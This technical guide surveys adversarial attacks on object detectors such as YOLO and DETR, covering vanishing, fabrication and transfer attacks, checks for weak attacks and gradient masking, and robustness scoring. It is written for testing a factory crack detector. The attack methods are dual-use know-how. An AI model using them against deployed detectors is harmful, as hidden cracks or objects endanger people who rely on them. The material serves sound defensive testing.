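The loss used in training already covers every candidate. TOG (short for Targeted adversarial Objectness Gradient) reuses it but swaps the list of true objects for a false one. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, set out which of the three terms in YOLOv3's loss (objectness, position and class) serve which failure:

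| Failure | List of objects given to the loss | Terms used | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | empty | objectness | lower the loss |
| Fabrication | empty | objectness | raise the loss |
| Mislabelling | same boxes, wrong class names | all, but only the class labels differ | lower the loss |
| Any error | the correct objects | all | raise the loss |

In the vanishing attack, the position and class terms drop out because they apply only to candidates matched with a real object, and the list contains none. Apart from a constant factor, what remains is

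L = −Σ log(1 − Cᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the objectness score of candidate i, between 0 and 1. A candidate with a score of 0.90 adds 2.30 to the sum and one with a score of 0.01 adds only 0.01, so the attack concentrates on the boxes that the detector is about to report. Raising the same sum produces false objects.

An untargeted attack, which accepts any error, gives the tester little control over the result. When Chow and colleagues ran one against Faster R-CNN on four sample photographs, the detector reported false objects in three and nothing in the fourth, a picture of two cats. The vanishing loss is the right choice for the bolt detector because an untargeted attack could use up its allowance creating false boxes and leave the crack detected.

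YOLO26 has no objectness score, so the formula needs adapting. The obvious substitute is the same sum over all the class scores, of which there are 672,000 for a COCO model with 80 classes, or 8,400 if "crack" is the only class. The tester should also compute the loss from the head that the factory will use, because a perturbation that suppresses detections from one head will not necessarily suppress them from the other.

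### The basic attack on YOLOv3

With these settings, Chow and colleagues attacked a YOLOv3 detector on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. The detector's mAP was 83.4 on the unmodified images. The vanishing attack reduced it to 0.3, and the fabrication attack to 1.4. The mislabelling attack reduced it to 4.6 when the target was the second most likely class and to 1.7 when the target was the least likely class. The vanishing attack also reduced the mAP of a YOLOv3 model trained on COCO from 54.9 to 0.5.

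Chow and colleagues also computed a universal perturbation from 12,800 training pictures, which lowered the VOC model's mAP to 14.2. For a smaller YOLOv3, the perturbation took eight hours to compute and 1.4 milliseconds to apply, which is fast enough for live video. They call the attack black-box because applying the perturbation requires no access to the detector. However, they trained each perturbation on the weights of its target detector, so a test plan should list the attack as white-box.

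These scores apply when the detector receives the attacked image at the size used to compute the attack. In their companion paper, Chow and colleagues made untargeted adversarial examples for YOLOv3 at 416 by 416 pixels, which reduced its score to 0.6 mAP. When they resized the examples, the score rose to 25.3 mAP at 352 by 352 and 12.2 at 480 by 480. They resized by copying pixels instead of blending them because this preserved the perturbation better, so ordinary resizing software might weaken the attack further.

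A tester who assumes the attacker alters the 1280 by 720 frame should therefore include the resizing in the attack. Resizing is simple arithmetic, so backpropagation can continue through it and give a gradient for each of the frame's 2,764,800 pixel values. The final check should still use the factory's own software from start to finish, on an image saved in the factory's file format.

### Attacks designed to transfer

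TOG's perturbations have little effect on detectors other than the one they were computed on. Later attacks try to solve this by using several surrogate models or by targeting something that detectors share.

*Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) builds on the idea that detectors use the rest of the scene to recognise an object. Its attack, CAA, makes the detector mislabel one "victim" object and changes the labels of other objects to fit. In one example, the attacker wants the detector to label one of two birds in a photograph as a table. Tables often appear with chairs, so the attack also makes the detector label the other bird as a chair and detect a chair that does not exist. CAA computes the perturbation on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together.

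With a perturbation limit of 10 out of 255 on 500 VOC photographs, relabelling only the victim fooled YOLOv3 in 53.8% of cases, and adding the matching objects raised this to 75.6%. Much of the improvement has little to do with context, since giving the extra objects random labels still fooled YOLOv3 in 69.2% of cases. On RetinaNet, a detector whose weights the attack did not use, the corresponding rates were 13.8%, 22.6% and 19.4%. Some of the gain may also come from extra attempts, because CAA adds one helper object at a time and tests the image on the target detector after each addition.

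EBAD, the attack by Cai, Tan and Asif, balances the losses of several surrogate models before adding them up. Detectors measure their losses on different scales, and for this kind of attack YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, so it dominates a plain sum. At ε = 10, attacks using the plain sum had success rates of 91.5% on YOLOv3 and 27.9% on Faster R-CNN. EBAD multiplies each loss by the average loss divided by that model's own loss. If the losses are 60 and 1, the average is 30.5, the multipliers are about 0.51 and 30.5, and each model contributes 30.5 to the total. Balancing raised success on Faster R-CNN to 71.1% and on RetinaNet from 11.6% to 30.9%, but lowered it slightly on YOLOv3, to 85.7%. EBAD can then adjust the multipliers using the target's loss on each attempt, which raised success on RetinaNet to 53.2% with at most five queries.

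*Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes OSFD, an attack that mainly targets the feature maps inside the detector's backbone rather than its final outputs. It weakens the features that correspond to objects and strengthens those around the objects' edges, which makes objects hard to tell apart from the background. Two detectors with quite different heads and losses may still depend on similar features, so this damage is more likely to transfer from one to the other.

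*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) targets a detector's speed rather than its accuracy. To overload NMS, it optimizes the perturbation so that candidate boxes pass the confidence cut-off and overlap one another as little as possible.

### Seven detectors under the same attacks

Published tests of these attacks use different images, detectors and metrics, so their success rates are hard to compare. Winter and colleagues ran CAA, EBAD, OSFD and Phantom Sponges under the same conditions. They attacked seven COCO-trained detectors using the VOC2007 test images and measured mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. They left out TOG because it transfers poorly.

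The table shows how much of its clean mAP each detector lost, as a percentage. For example, OSFD computed on YOLOv3 cut that detector's mAP from 75.8 to 6.6, a loss of 91.3%. A dagger (†) marks results where the attack used the detector's own weights. The EBAD column shows results for the version aimed at YOLOv3.

| Detector (backbone) | Clean mAP | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 30 | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | Phantom Sponges |
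|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 75.8 | 92.1† | 74.5† | 91.3† | 70.4 | 67.3 | 16.0† |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 79.3 | 95.7† | 72.5† | 90.7 | 95.7† | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| FCOS (ResNet-50) | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4† | 10.9 |
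| YOLOX-l (CSPNet) | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO (Swin-L) | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

YOLOX, a YOLO version from 2021, and DINO, a transformer-based detector, look far more robust than YOLOv3 in the CAA column. But CAA used YOLOv3's weights and had no access to theirs, so YOLOX and DINO faced only transfer attacks. Winter and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the newer models' robustness. It can't fully explain it, because FCOS and DETR also faced only transfer attacks and lost much more than YOLOX to CAA. Unlike YOLOX, however, FCOS and DETR have the same type of backbone as Faster R-CNN, one of CAA's two surrogates.

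The backbone seems to matter a lot for OSFD. In every row, the most damaging version of OSFD is the one made on a detector with the same or the most similar backbone. FCOS and DETR lost most to the version made on Faster R-CNN, which also uses ResNet-50. DINO lost most to the version made on Mask R-CNN, which also uses a Swin transformer. YOLOX lost most to the version made on YOLOv3, whose Darknet backbone is a predecessor of YOLOX's. This pattern is consistent with OSFD being an attack on backbone features. TOG shows no such pattern. Chow and colleagues found that perturbations made on a Faster R-CNN hardly affected an SSD detector with the same type of backbone, VGG16. The SSD detector's mAP went from 76.1 to 75.8.

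This makes OSFD a good choice for the bolt detector's transfer run, which is planned on the public parent file. A model trained further from that file has the same backbone design and probably similar features. Winter and colleagues conclude that no attack in their benchmark can compromise modern detectors in a realistic black-box setting. Their DINO results support this reasonably well, although a 40.2% loss is considerable. Their YOLOX results contradict it, since the model lost 84.3% of its mAP to an attack that did not use its weights.

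This benchmark doesn't show how DINO would perform under a white-box attack, but results on other models are not encouraging. Chow and colleagues attacked five detectors on VOC with gradients from their own weights, and all five fell below 3 mAP despite different designs and clean scores from 67 to 83. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, 2025) introduced the AFOG attack and showed that it also works on twelve large detection transformers. Winter and colleagues later tried AFOG on DETR. DINO's losses in the table are best read as a minimum for what an attacker with its weights could achieve.

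The columns also differ in intensity and purpose, so they do not rank the attacks fairly. OSFD did more damage to every detector than EBAD at ε = 30, with about half the visible change as measured by LPIPS. But EBAD was at a disadvantage on detectors other than its surrogates. Winter and colleagues let it query only those surrogates, so it could not adjust its multipliers to YOLOX or DINO the way its inventors intended. A successful Phantom Sponges attack should reduce mAP only slightly, and its effect on speed needs a separate measurement.

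Raising EBAD's ε from 10 to 30 and then 50 badly distorted the images but lowered YOLOv3's mAP only from 22.0 to 19.3 and then 18.1. EBAD is designed to change the label of a chosen object, not to erase every object in the picture, and the remaining 18 points probably reflect that goal more than any robustness in the detector. If mAP stops falling as ε rises, the tester should try another loss before concluding that the detector is robust.

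None of the four attacks in the benchmark is a vanishing attack, because Winter and colleagues found no recent one with available code. Their results therefore don't cover the failure that matters most for the bolt detector, and testing for it requires a loss like TOG's.

### YOLOv8 and later

White-box research still relies heavily on old models. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) compares five open-source attacks, including TOG and EBAD, on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and uses newer detectors mainly to study transfer. There appear to be no published white-box results for YOLO11 or YOLO26 with a small L∞ limit.

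The closest results suggest that newer versions are also vulnerable. Pham and colleagues use an attack that limits overall distortion instead of the change to each pixel. They report a success rate of 93.25% on one-stage detectors such as YOLO and 92.47% on two-stage ones. Adversarial images that they computed on YOLOv8x, the largest YOLOv8 model, also fooled Faster R-CNN in 80.44% of cases and RetinaNet in 84.37%. Printed-style patches are not limited to small changes. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that one such patch, computed on YOLOv9, reduced that detector's mAP to 6.95% on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs.

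Neither result gives the mAP of a current YOLO model at 8/255, so anyone who needs that number has to measure it. Chow and colleagues' ten-step attack on YOLOv3 took about one second per image. At that speed, attacking 1,000 factory images at the plan's four intensities would take a little over an hour. OSFD would take about 12 hours for each intensity.

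## Checking that the attack was strong enough

A detector can look robust because the attack on it was weak. AARD, a defence for the SSD detector, kept 41.5 mAP under attack at ε = 8/255 in its developers' tests. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, attacked the released model again with the same ε, but with PGD steps of ε/4 instead of ε. The score fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended SSD. AARD depended on a component that recognised adversarial images only when the perturbations were large, so several small steps got past it.

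Because a better attack might find a more harmful perturbation, a tester has to test the attack before trusting a good result.

### Gradient masking

Sometimes a harmful perturbation exists but following the gradient does not lead to it, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Yet raising a value from 44 to 52 changes its rounded value from 32 to 64. The rounding prevents PGD from finding the weakness, even though it makes this change four times as large.

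*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. These defences used operations such as rounding, added randomness, or ran computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks adapted to each case broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

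A year later, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) published a checklist based on such failures. They warned against following it blindly, because a useless defence could pass every item.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attributed some weak tests to PGD's fixed step size and to the usual classification loss, whose gradient can shrink to zero when a classifier is very confident. Dividing one classifier's raw scores by a constant made PGD much more effective against it, even though this changes none of the classifier's decisions. They combined four attacks, including one that uses no gradients, into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported for all but two of more than 50 published classifiers, and more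 than 10 points lower for 13 of them. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than a final one.

### Six checks

These checks adapt the published lists to a detector. A small set of images is enough to find most faults.

1. Raise ε. Every perturbation that fits within 4/255 also fits within 8/255, so the damage should grow, or at least not shrink. The tester should continue far beyond the planned range. At 128/255, an attack can turn any picture into uniform grey, so if a vanishing attack still leaves cracks detected, its loss or its code is faulty.

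2. Compare PGD with FGSM. Many steps should do at least as much damage as one. If FGSM does more, PGD is probably stuck or has an unsuitable step size.

3. Add steps and restarts. The tester should double the number of steps until the result stops changing, then repeat the attack from several random starting points within the limit. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten starting points work well. A crack counts as missed if any run hides it, because an attacker needs only one success. A smooth, flattening loss curve is not evidence of robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, found similar average curves for small image classifiers that differed substantially in accuracy under attack.

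4. Check the step size. Ten steps of 0.5 can move a pixel value by only 5, so they cannot use a limit of 8. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of classifiers for cybersecurity data, PGD was weaker than FGSM with steps of 0.01 and overtook it only at steps of 0.05 or more. The units matter too. Some detectors need pixel values divided by a standard deviation, often about 0.225 on the 0-to-1 scale. If the attack code applies ε = 0.031 after this division, the real limit is only 0.007, or less than 2/255. *GraphRectify* (2026) avoids this error by converting both ε and the step size.

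5. Compare white-box and transfer attacks. An attack that uses the detector's own weights should do more damage than the same attack computed on another model. OSFD passed this check on all three detectors for which Winter and colleagues ran it both ways. If the transfer attack does more damage, gradient masking is a likely cause. A black-box attack that uses no gradients provides a similar comparison.

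6. Try random noise of the same size. Noise should do much less damage than the attack. In *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, noise with the same L∞ size lowered the detectors' scores by 9.8–15.9%, compared with 64.8–86.8% for PGD. If noise hides a crack that the attack failed to hide, the attack needs work.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposes six indicators that can automate part of this check. They detect when an attack's search has gone wrong, and the paper gives a fix for each problem.

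### When mAP hides a weak attack

A detector can pass the first check when measured by mAP but fail it when measured by missed objects. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked EMS-YOLO, a detector whose units communicate in on-off pulses, as nerve cells do. Their PGD attack lowered the sum of the detector's confidence scores, so it was in effect a vanishing attack. The table compares EMS-YOLO with YOLOv3-tiny, the conventional detector that its detection head is derived from.

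| Detector and attack | ε (L∞) | Reduction in number of boxes | mAP lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMS-YOLO, PGD, 10 steps | 2/255 | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| EMS-YOLO, PGD, 10 steps | 4/255 | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| EMS-YOLO, PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 29.0% | 92.0% |
| EMS-YOLO, APGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 89.0% | 89.4% |
| YOLOv3-tiny, PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 99.6% | 95.9% |

The attack limited to 8/255 removed only 29.0% of the boxes, although it could have used the perturbations found at 2/255, which removed 75.4%. APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size, removed 89.0%. The mAP column doesn't reveal that the 8/255 attack was too weak, because mAP still falls as ε grows.

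Kang and Baek interpret the 8/255 result as a new kind of failure, in which the detector keeps returning boxes but nearly all of them are wrong. This could be dangerous in a car or factory, because software that only counts detections would raise no alarm. They also argue against gradient masking, partly because the attack removes more boxes with more steps. Their evidence on masking is reasonable, but their conclusion that ten steps were enough does not hold for a test of vanishing, because at 8/255 the ten-step attack was far from the best available at removing boxes.

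The stronger attack also left a slightly higher mAP, 5.6 instead of 4.2, which the checks count as anomalous. However, this difference of 1.4 points is less than half the 3 points by which the clean mAP could vary between runs. An attack that lowers confidence scores also does not directly minimise mAP. The tester should therefore apply the checks to the failure named in the plan and to the attack's own loss, as well as to mAP.

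### Settings for a detector

Li and colleagues did not use AutoAttack directly because it runs slowly on detectors and some of its attacks only suit classifiers. They did apply its lesson about step size, testing ε/10, ε/4, ε/2 and ε, and found that ε/4 gave the strongest attack. They ran PGD for 20 steps with three different losses.

The loss used in the attack made a large difference to the measured robustness. An SSD detector trained to resist attacks kept 19.6 mAP when the attack targeted the class scores and 38.1 mAP when it targeted the box positions. Testing with only the position attack would have overstated the detector's robustness.

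The strength of a vanishing attack also depends on the formula for its loss. A detector typically uses a sigmoid function to convert a raw score into a confidence C between 0 and 1. If the attack minimises the plain sum of the confidences, the slope of the loss with respect to each raw score is C(1 − C). This is 0.25 for a box with a confidence of 0.5 but only 0.001 for a box at 0.999, so the boxes that are hardest to remove have little influence on the attack. TOG's loss, −log(1 − C), has a slope of C, which stays large for confident boxes. When Kang and Baek switched from the plain sum to a loss based on the differences between raw scores, the share of boxes removed at 8/255 rose from 29.0% to 69.1%.

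A sensible main test for the bolt detector is to run an attack with TOG's vanishing loss for 20 steps of size ε/4 from each of three random starts, and keep the worst result for each image. The step sizes for the plan's four intensities are then 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 out of 255. TOG's original ten-step attack takes about one second per image, so at that speed, testing 1,000 images at all four intensities would take nearly seven hours.

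The tester should also run APGD for 100 steps on a subset of the images. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε. At set points, it halves the step size and returns to the best perturbation found so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps improved the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. If APGD hides noticeably more cracks than the main test did on the same images, the main test was too weak.

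### Two attacks that stopped working

TOG's untargeted attack eliminated nearly all the accuracy of the YOLOv3 implementation that comes with TOG, but it reduced accuracy much less for the one in MMDetection, a widely used library of detectors. Winter and colleagues' full results, measured in mAP, show the same pattern for every version of TOG.

| TOG version | TOG's YOLOv3 | MMDetection's YOLOv3 |
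|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.72 | 75.84 |
| Untargeted | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| Vanishing | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| Fabrication | 37.09 | 68.15 |
| Mislabelling, second most likely class | 20.53 | 70.24 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 16.44 | 69.68 |

The right-hand column shows how poorly TOG transfers to MMDetection's YOLOv3, not how robust that detector is. OSFD, using the detector's own weights, cut its score to 6.6, so a tester who took 59.47 as the worst case would be too high by more than 50 points. TOG is a weak threat from an outsider who has only a different implementation of YOLOv3, and 59.47 is a fair estimate of the detector's score under that attack.

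Chow and colleagues reported that their vanishing attack reduced YOLOv3 to 0.3 mAP, but in the left-hand column it reduced the model only to 17.22. The clean scores also differ (83.4 in their test and 78.72 here), so the set-ups were not identical. A large gap may come from an error in the attack code, so a tester should reproduce a published result on the published model before attacking a new one.

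The AFOG attack failed in a different way. With changes of up to 30 out of 255, it cut DETR to 13.23 mAP, but resizing the attacked images to their original dimensions brought the score back to 66.56. The detector's weights were the same in both tests. The resizing had disrupted the attack pattern, which AFOG computed for a different pixel grid.

Winter and colleagues left AFOG out of their benchmark for this reason, which makes sense in a comparison of attacks that should work under changed conditions. AFOG's results don't show that DETR is robust at the original image size, because AFOG did not account for the resizing. OSFD perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN left DETR with about 5 mAP. AFOG is still useful for measuring DETR's sensitivity at the size the network receives. In Yahn's tests on COCO, it cut DETR's score from 42.1 to 4.1 at about 8/255.

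An attack that includes the resizing step avoids this problem as long as the resizing is always the same. If the size or position of the image varies, the attack can average the gradient over many random variations at each step, a method called Expectation over Transformation. Without this averaging, even a tiny movement may make the attack fail. *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) gives an example in which a model labelled an attacked picture a tennis ball with 75.65% confidence, but labelled it a Labrador after a one-degree rotation.

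### Rounding and JPEG compression

Saving an attacked image rounds PGD's fractional pixel values, which can move each one by up to 0.5 levels even when ε is a whole number of levels. This hardly matters at ε = 8, but at ε = 2 the shift can be a quarter of ε, and a change of 0.4 is rounded to zero. The final score therefore has to come from the saved image.

JPEG compression weakens perturbations more, because it discards fine detail. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that it often reversed small FGSM perturbations but failed against larger ones. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), one-step adversarial examples survived changes such as blur, noise and JPEG better than many-step ones did. FGSM could therefore beat PGD on compressed images even if the detector's gradients are sound. To check whether compression or faulty gradients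 explain such a result, the tester should first compare the attacks on uncompressed images.

A later result suggests that light compression gives little protection. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested three detectors of this type against attacks with ε from 2 to 8. Saving the attacked images as JPEGs at quality 90 improved the detectors' results slightly, but at stronger compression the loss of image quality outweighed the benefit.

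Those attacks did not plan for the compression. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) had proposed JPEG at quality 75, rescaling and a reduction to 3 bits per colour value as defences. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a classifier with these defences to 0%. Their method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the real compression g whenever the image goes forward through the network f. When computing the gradient, it treats the compression as if it had changed nothing:

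∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The approximation works because a compressed image is close to the original. The attack often needs more steps because each one is less accurate, so the tester should repeat the third check with compression switched on.

The same method can handle rounding inside the network. Many small factory computers run a version of the detector that rounds its values to 8-bit integers, and this rounding leaves no useful gradient. The tester can compute gradients on the original version, but must score the attacked images on the version the factory runs.

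## Scoring the damage and comparing YOLO versions

Each detector gets two mAP scores, one on clean images and one on attacked images. Published tests compare these scores in three ways, which can rank the same detectors differently. Suppose an attack lowers detector A from 60 to 48 mAP and detector B from 30 to 22.

| Score | Calculation | A | B | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | clean − attacked | 12 points | 8 points | B |
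| Relative drop | (clean − attacked) / clean | 20% | 27% | A |
| Surviving mAP | attacked | 48 | 22 | A |

The absolute drop favours weak detectors because their scores have less room to fall, and a detector that never finds anything loses zero points. The relative drop adjusts for different starting scores, but only roughly, since a weak detector may find only large, obvious objects that are also hard to hide. Someone who has to use the detector under attack needs to know the surviving mAP. However, this measure mixes robustness with ordinary accuracy, so a detector can rank first just because it started with a higher score.

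*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested camouflage-like patches on several YOLO versions and found that some small models unexpectedly lost much less AP than larger ones. The paper attributes this to the smallest models in a family starting about 20 points below the largest. Reporting both original scores lets readers work out all three figures and notice such gaps.

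### Telling one failure from another

Two attacks can result in the same mAP but cause quite different failures. Winter and colleagues added two scores to distinguish these failures. AP_loc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a box in the right place counts as correct even if its class name is wrong. The Classification Success Ratio (CSR) is the share of all true objects that the detector both finds and names correctly. For each true object, the scoring software takes the most confident box that overlaps it enough and checks whether its class is correct.

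The table converts their percentage drops for YOLOv3 into the scores that remained.

| Attack on YOLOv3 | mAP | AP_loc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 19.3 | 64.1 | 42.0 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 6.0 | 38.1 | 27.6 |
| OSFD | 6.6 | 5.2 | 25.6 |
| Phantom Sponges | 63.7 | 71.6 | 76.0 |

After EBAD, the detector still finds most objects but gives many of them the wrong name, which is the goal of a mislabelling attack. CAA and OSFD leave nearly the same mAP, but AP_loc, which scores finding objects regardless of the name given, is seven times higher after CAA. After OSFD, the detector finds and correctly names a quarter of the objects, yet AP_loc is only 5.2, probably because of false boxes. False boxes lower AP_loc when they outrank the correct ones, but those that don't overlap an object have no effect on CSR.

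Winter and colleagues describe CSR as independent of localisation failures, but their formula divides by all true objects, so a missed object lowers it too. If a detector places boxes on 80 of 100 objects and names 60 of those correctly, its CSR is 60%. Dividing by the 80 located objects would measure naming alone and give 75%. Their published results for these two scores also contain identical rows for FCOS and Mask R-CNN, probably because of a copying error, and the numbers fit FCOS better.

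Attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal, measures a chosen failure more directly. It depends on how the tester defines success and what the tester divides by. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 cracks in clean images and an attack hides 40 of those 80. The success rate is 50% when divided by the 80 cracks found before the attack, or 40% when divided by all 100. A tester who counts every crack missed after the attack gets 60%, which includes the 20 that the detector missed in the clean images.

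Success rate and mAP can lead to very different conclusions about the same attack. *BadDet+* (2026) examined UBA, an attack that tampers with training data so that a hidden trigger makes objects disappear. On images containing the trigger, UBA left Faster R-CNN with only 3.75 mAP, which suggests complete success, but its success rate was 44.35%. On FCOS, the figures were 4.89 mAP and 28.65%. UBA works differently from an input perturbation, but the same scoring problem applies to both because mAP can collapse for reasons other than objects disappearing.

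For the bolt detector, the most useful pair of scores is the share of cracks missed and the number of false alarms per image, both at the factory's confidence cut-off. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) reports this pair alongside mAP for radar image detectors. Its strongest patch made a YOLOv5 model miss 41.3% of objects and raise about one false alarm per image. AP_loc and CSR would add little for the bolts because "crack" is the only class, which makes AP_loc the same as mAP and CSR the share of cracks found.

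### When the boxes stay but are wrong

The ten-step PGD attack at 8/255 cut the mAP of EMS-YOLO, which is built from spiking units, from 52.8 to 4.2 but removed only 29% of its boxes. In one of the photographs that Kang and Baek used, EMS-YOLO drew five boxes both before and after the attack, but afterwards all five were on areas with no object. The conventional YOLOv3-tiny drew no boxes on the attacked version of that photograph.

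To measure this, they define a Quality Corruption Index:

QCI = relative mAP drop (%) − reduction in number of boxes (%)

For EMS-YOLO the index is 92.0 − 29.0 = +63.0, and for YOLOv3-tiny it is 95.9 − 99.6 = −3.7. A large positive value means that many boxes remain but most are wrong. Individual images vary a lot around the average. In a per-image version of the index, 88% of images showed more loss of accuracy than of boxes, and the other 12% showed the reverse.

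The index also depends on the confidence cut-off, because Kang and Baek counted boxes above 0.25 but computed mAP from boxes down to 0.001. At 2/255, EMS-YOLO's index was −16.3. The attack had probably lowered the confidence of many correct boxes to between 0.001 and 0.25, where they still counted towards mAP.

This pattern is rare so far. The three other spiking detectors in the study lost most of their boxes, as did conventional YOLOv8s and YOLOX-S models. Even EMS-YOLO lost 89% of its boxes to a stronger attack. But an attacker can also keep the count steady on ordinary detectors with a mislabelling attack, which changes the labels and leaves the boxes in place. A factory should therefore not rely on a count of detections to notice an attack, and a tester should check whether the remaining boxes are correct.

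### Forty-two YOLO models compared

Apostolidis and Papakostas ran one of the broadest comparisons of YOLO versions under attack. They tested 42 models, from YOLOv3 to YOLO11, on 5,000 resized COCO images. They used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, to generate FGSM and PGD examples at five intensities from 0.01 to 0.1.

The paper describes the test as black-box. FGSM and PGD both need gradients, so the perturbations must have come from a surrogate model, which the paper does not name. This is a serious omission because part of the ranking may reflect how closely each detector resembles the surrogate.

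At ε = 0.01, no model lost more than 0.4 points. At ε = 0.1, losses ranged from 4.3 points (YOLOX-X, the largest YOLOX) to 12.1 points (YOLO11n, the smallest YOLO11) under FGSM, and from 2.8 points (YOLOX-X again) to 8.2 points under PGD. Larger models usually lost less than smaller ones of the same version. Apostolidis and Papakostas concluded that YOLOX is the most robust YOLO version, especially in its larger sizes.

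That conclusion is based on absolute drops. The next table adds the relative drop and the remaining mAP at ε = 0.1, calculated from their figures.

| Model | Original mAP | After resizing | FGSM: points lost | FGSM: share lost | FGSM: mAP left | PGD: points lost | PGD: share lost | PGD: mAP left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 6.4 | 23.0% | 21.4 | 3.9 | 14.0% | 23.9 |
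| YOLOv4 | 28.2 | 28.9 | 6.2 | 21.5% | 22.7 | 4.6 | 15.9% | 24.3 |
| YOLOX-X | 51.1 | 35.4 | 4.3 | 12.1% | 31.1 | 2.8 | 7.9% | 32.6 |
| YOLOv8x | 54.0 | 50.7 | 7.2 | 14.2% | 43.5 | 4.9 | 9.7% | 45.8 |
| YOLOv9-e | 55.6 | 52.5 | 7.0 | 13.3% | 45.5 | 4.5 | 8.6% | 48.0 |
| YOLOv10x | 54.4 | 51.0 | 7.5 | 14.7% | 43.5 | 4.8 | 9.4% | 46.2 |
| YOLO11x | 54.7 | 51.6 | 6.5 | 12.6% | 45.1 | 4.0 | 7.8% | 47.6 |
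| YOLO11n | 39.5 | 36.8 | 12.1 | 32.9% | 24.7 | 8.2 | 22.3% | 28.6 |

YOLOX-X's lead nearly disappears. It lost 12.1% of its mAP to FGSM, compared with 12.6% for YOLO11x. Under PGD, YOLOX-X lost 7.9% and YOLO11x lost 7.8%, which is effectively a tie because the published drops have only one decimal place. YOLO11x kept more mAP than YOLOX-X at every intensity, by 14 to 15 points at ε = 0.1. YOLOv9-e kept the most of all 42 models.

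The case for YOLOX is somewhat better among small models. YOLOX-S and YOLO11s have about the same number of weights, and FGSM reduced mAP by 20.7% for YOLOX-S and 24.0% for YOLO11s. But YOLO11s still had the higher mAP after the attack, at 33.3 compared with 21.5 for YOLOX-S.

Apostolidis and Papakostas say they could not compute confidence intervals because they did not retrain the models. Resampling the 5,000 images would at least have shown how much each score depends on the choice of images. That dependence matters even more for their results on single classes. Under PGD, "toaster" was the most robust class for YOLOv9 and YOLO11 but the most vulnerable for YOLOv8 and YOLOv10. COCO's test images contain only a handful of toasters, so one or two detections could produce this result. Their results by object size are likely to be steadier. FGSM did the most damage to small objects in YOLOX,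 YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, which is a concern for anyone using these models to find fine cracks.

### What resizing did to YOLOX

Before any attack, resizing lowered YOLOX-X's mAP from 51.1 to 35.4. All four YOLOX models lost between 13.4 and 15.7 points. No other model lost more than 4.0, and YOLOv4 gained 0.7.

The study does not investigate the drop, but a preprocessing mismatch may be the cause. For example, the resized images may have reached YOLOX with the wrong colour order or pixel range. YOLOX-X behaved normally on degraded images that had not gone through this resizing, losing only 0.9 points to fog, which supports this inference.

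If there was a mismatch, the attack results for YOLOX reflect a faulty set-up. This could even make the model look robust, because a detector that already misses the difficult objects has mostly easy ones left to detect, and a weak perturbation is less likely to hide those. Apostolidis and Papakostas suggest treating resizing as an implicit attack. Counted that way, resizing and FGSM together lowered YOLOX-X's score by 20.0 of its original 51.1 points (39%) and YOLO11x's by 9.6 of 54.7 (18%).

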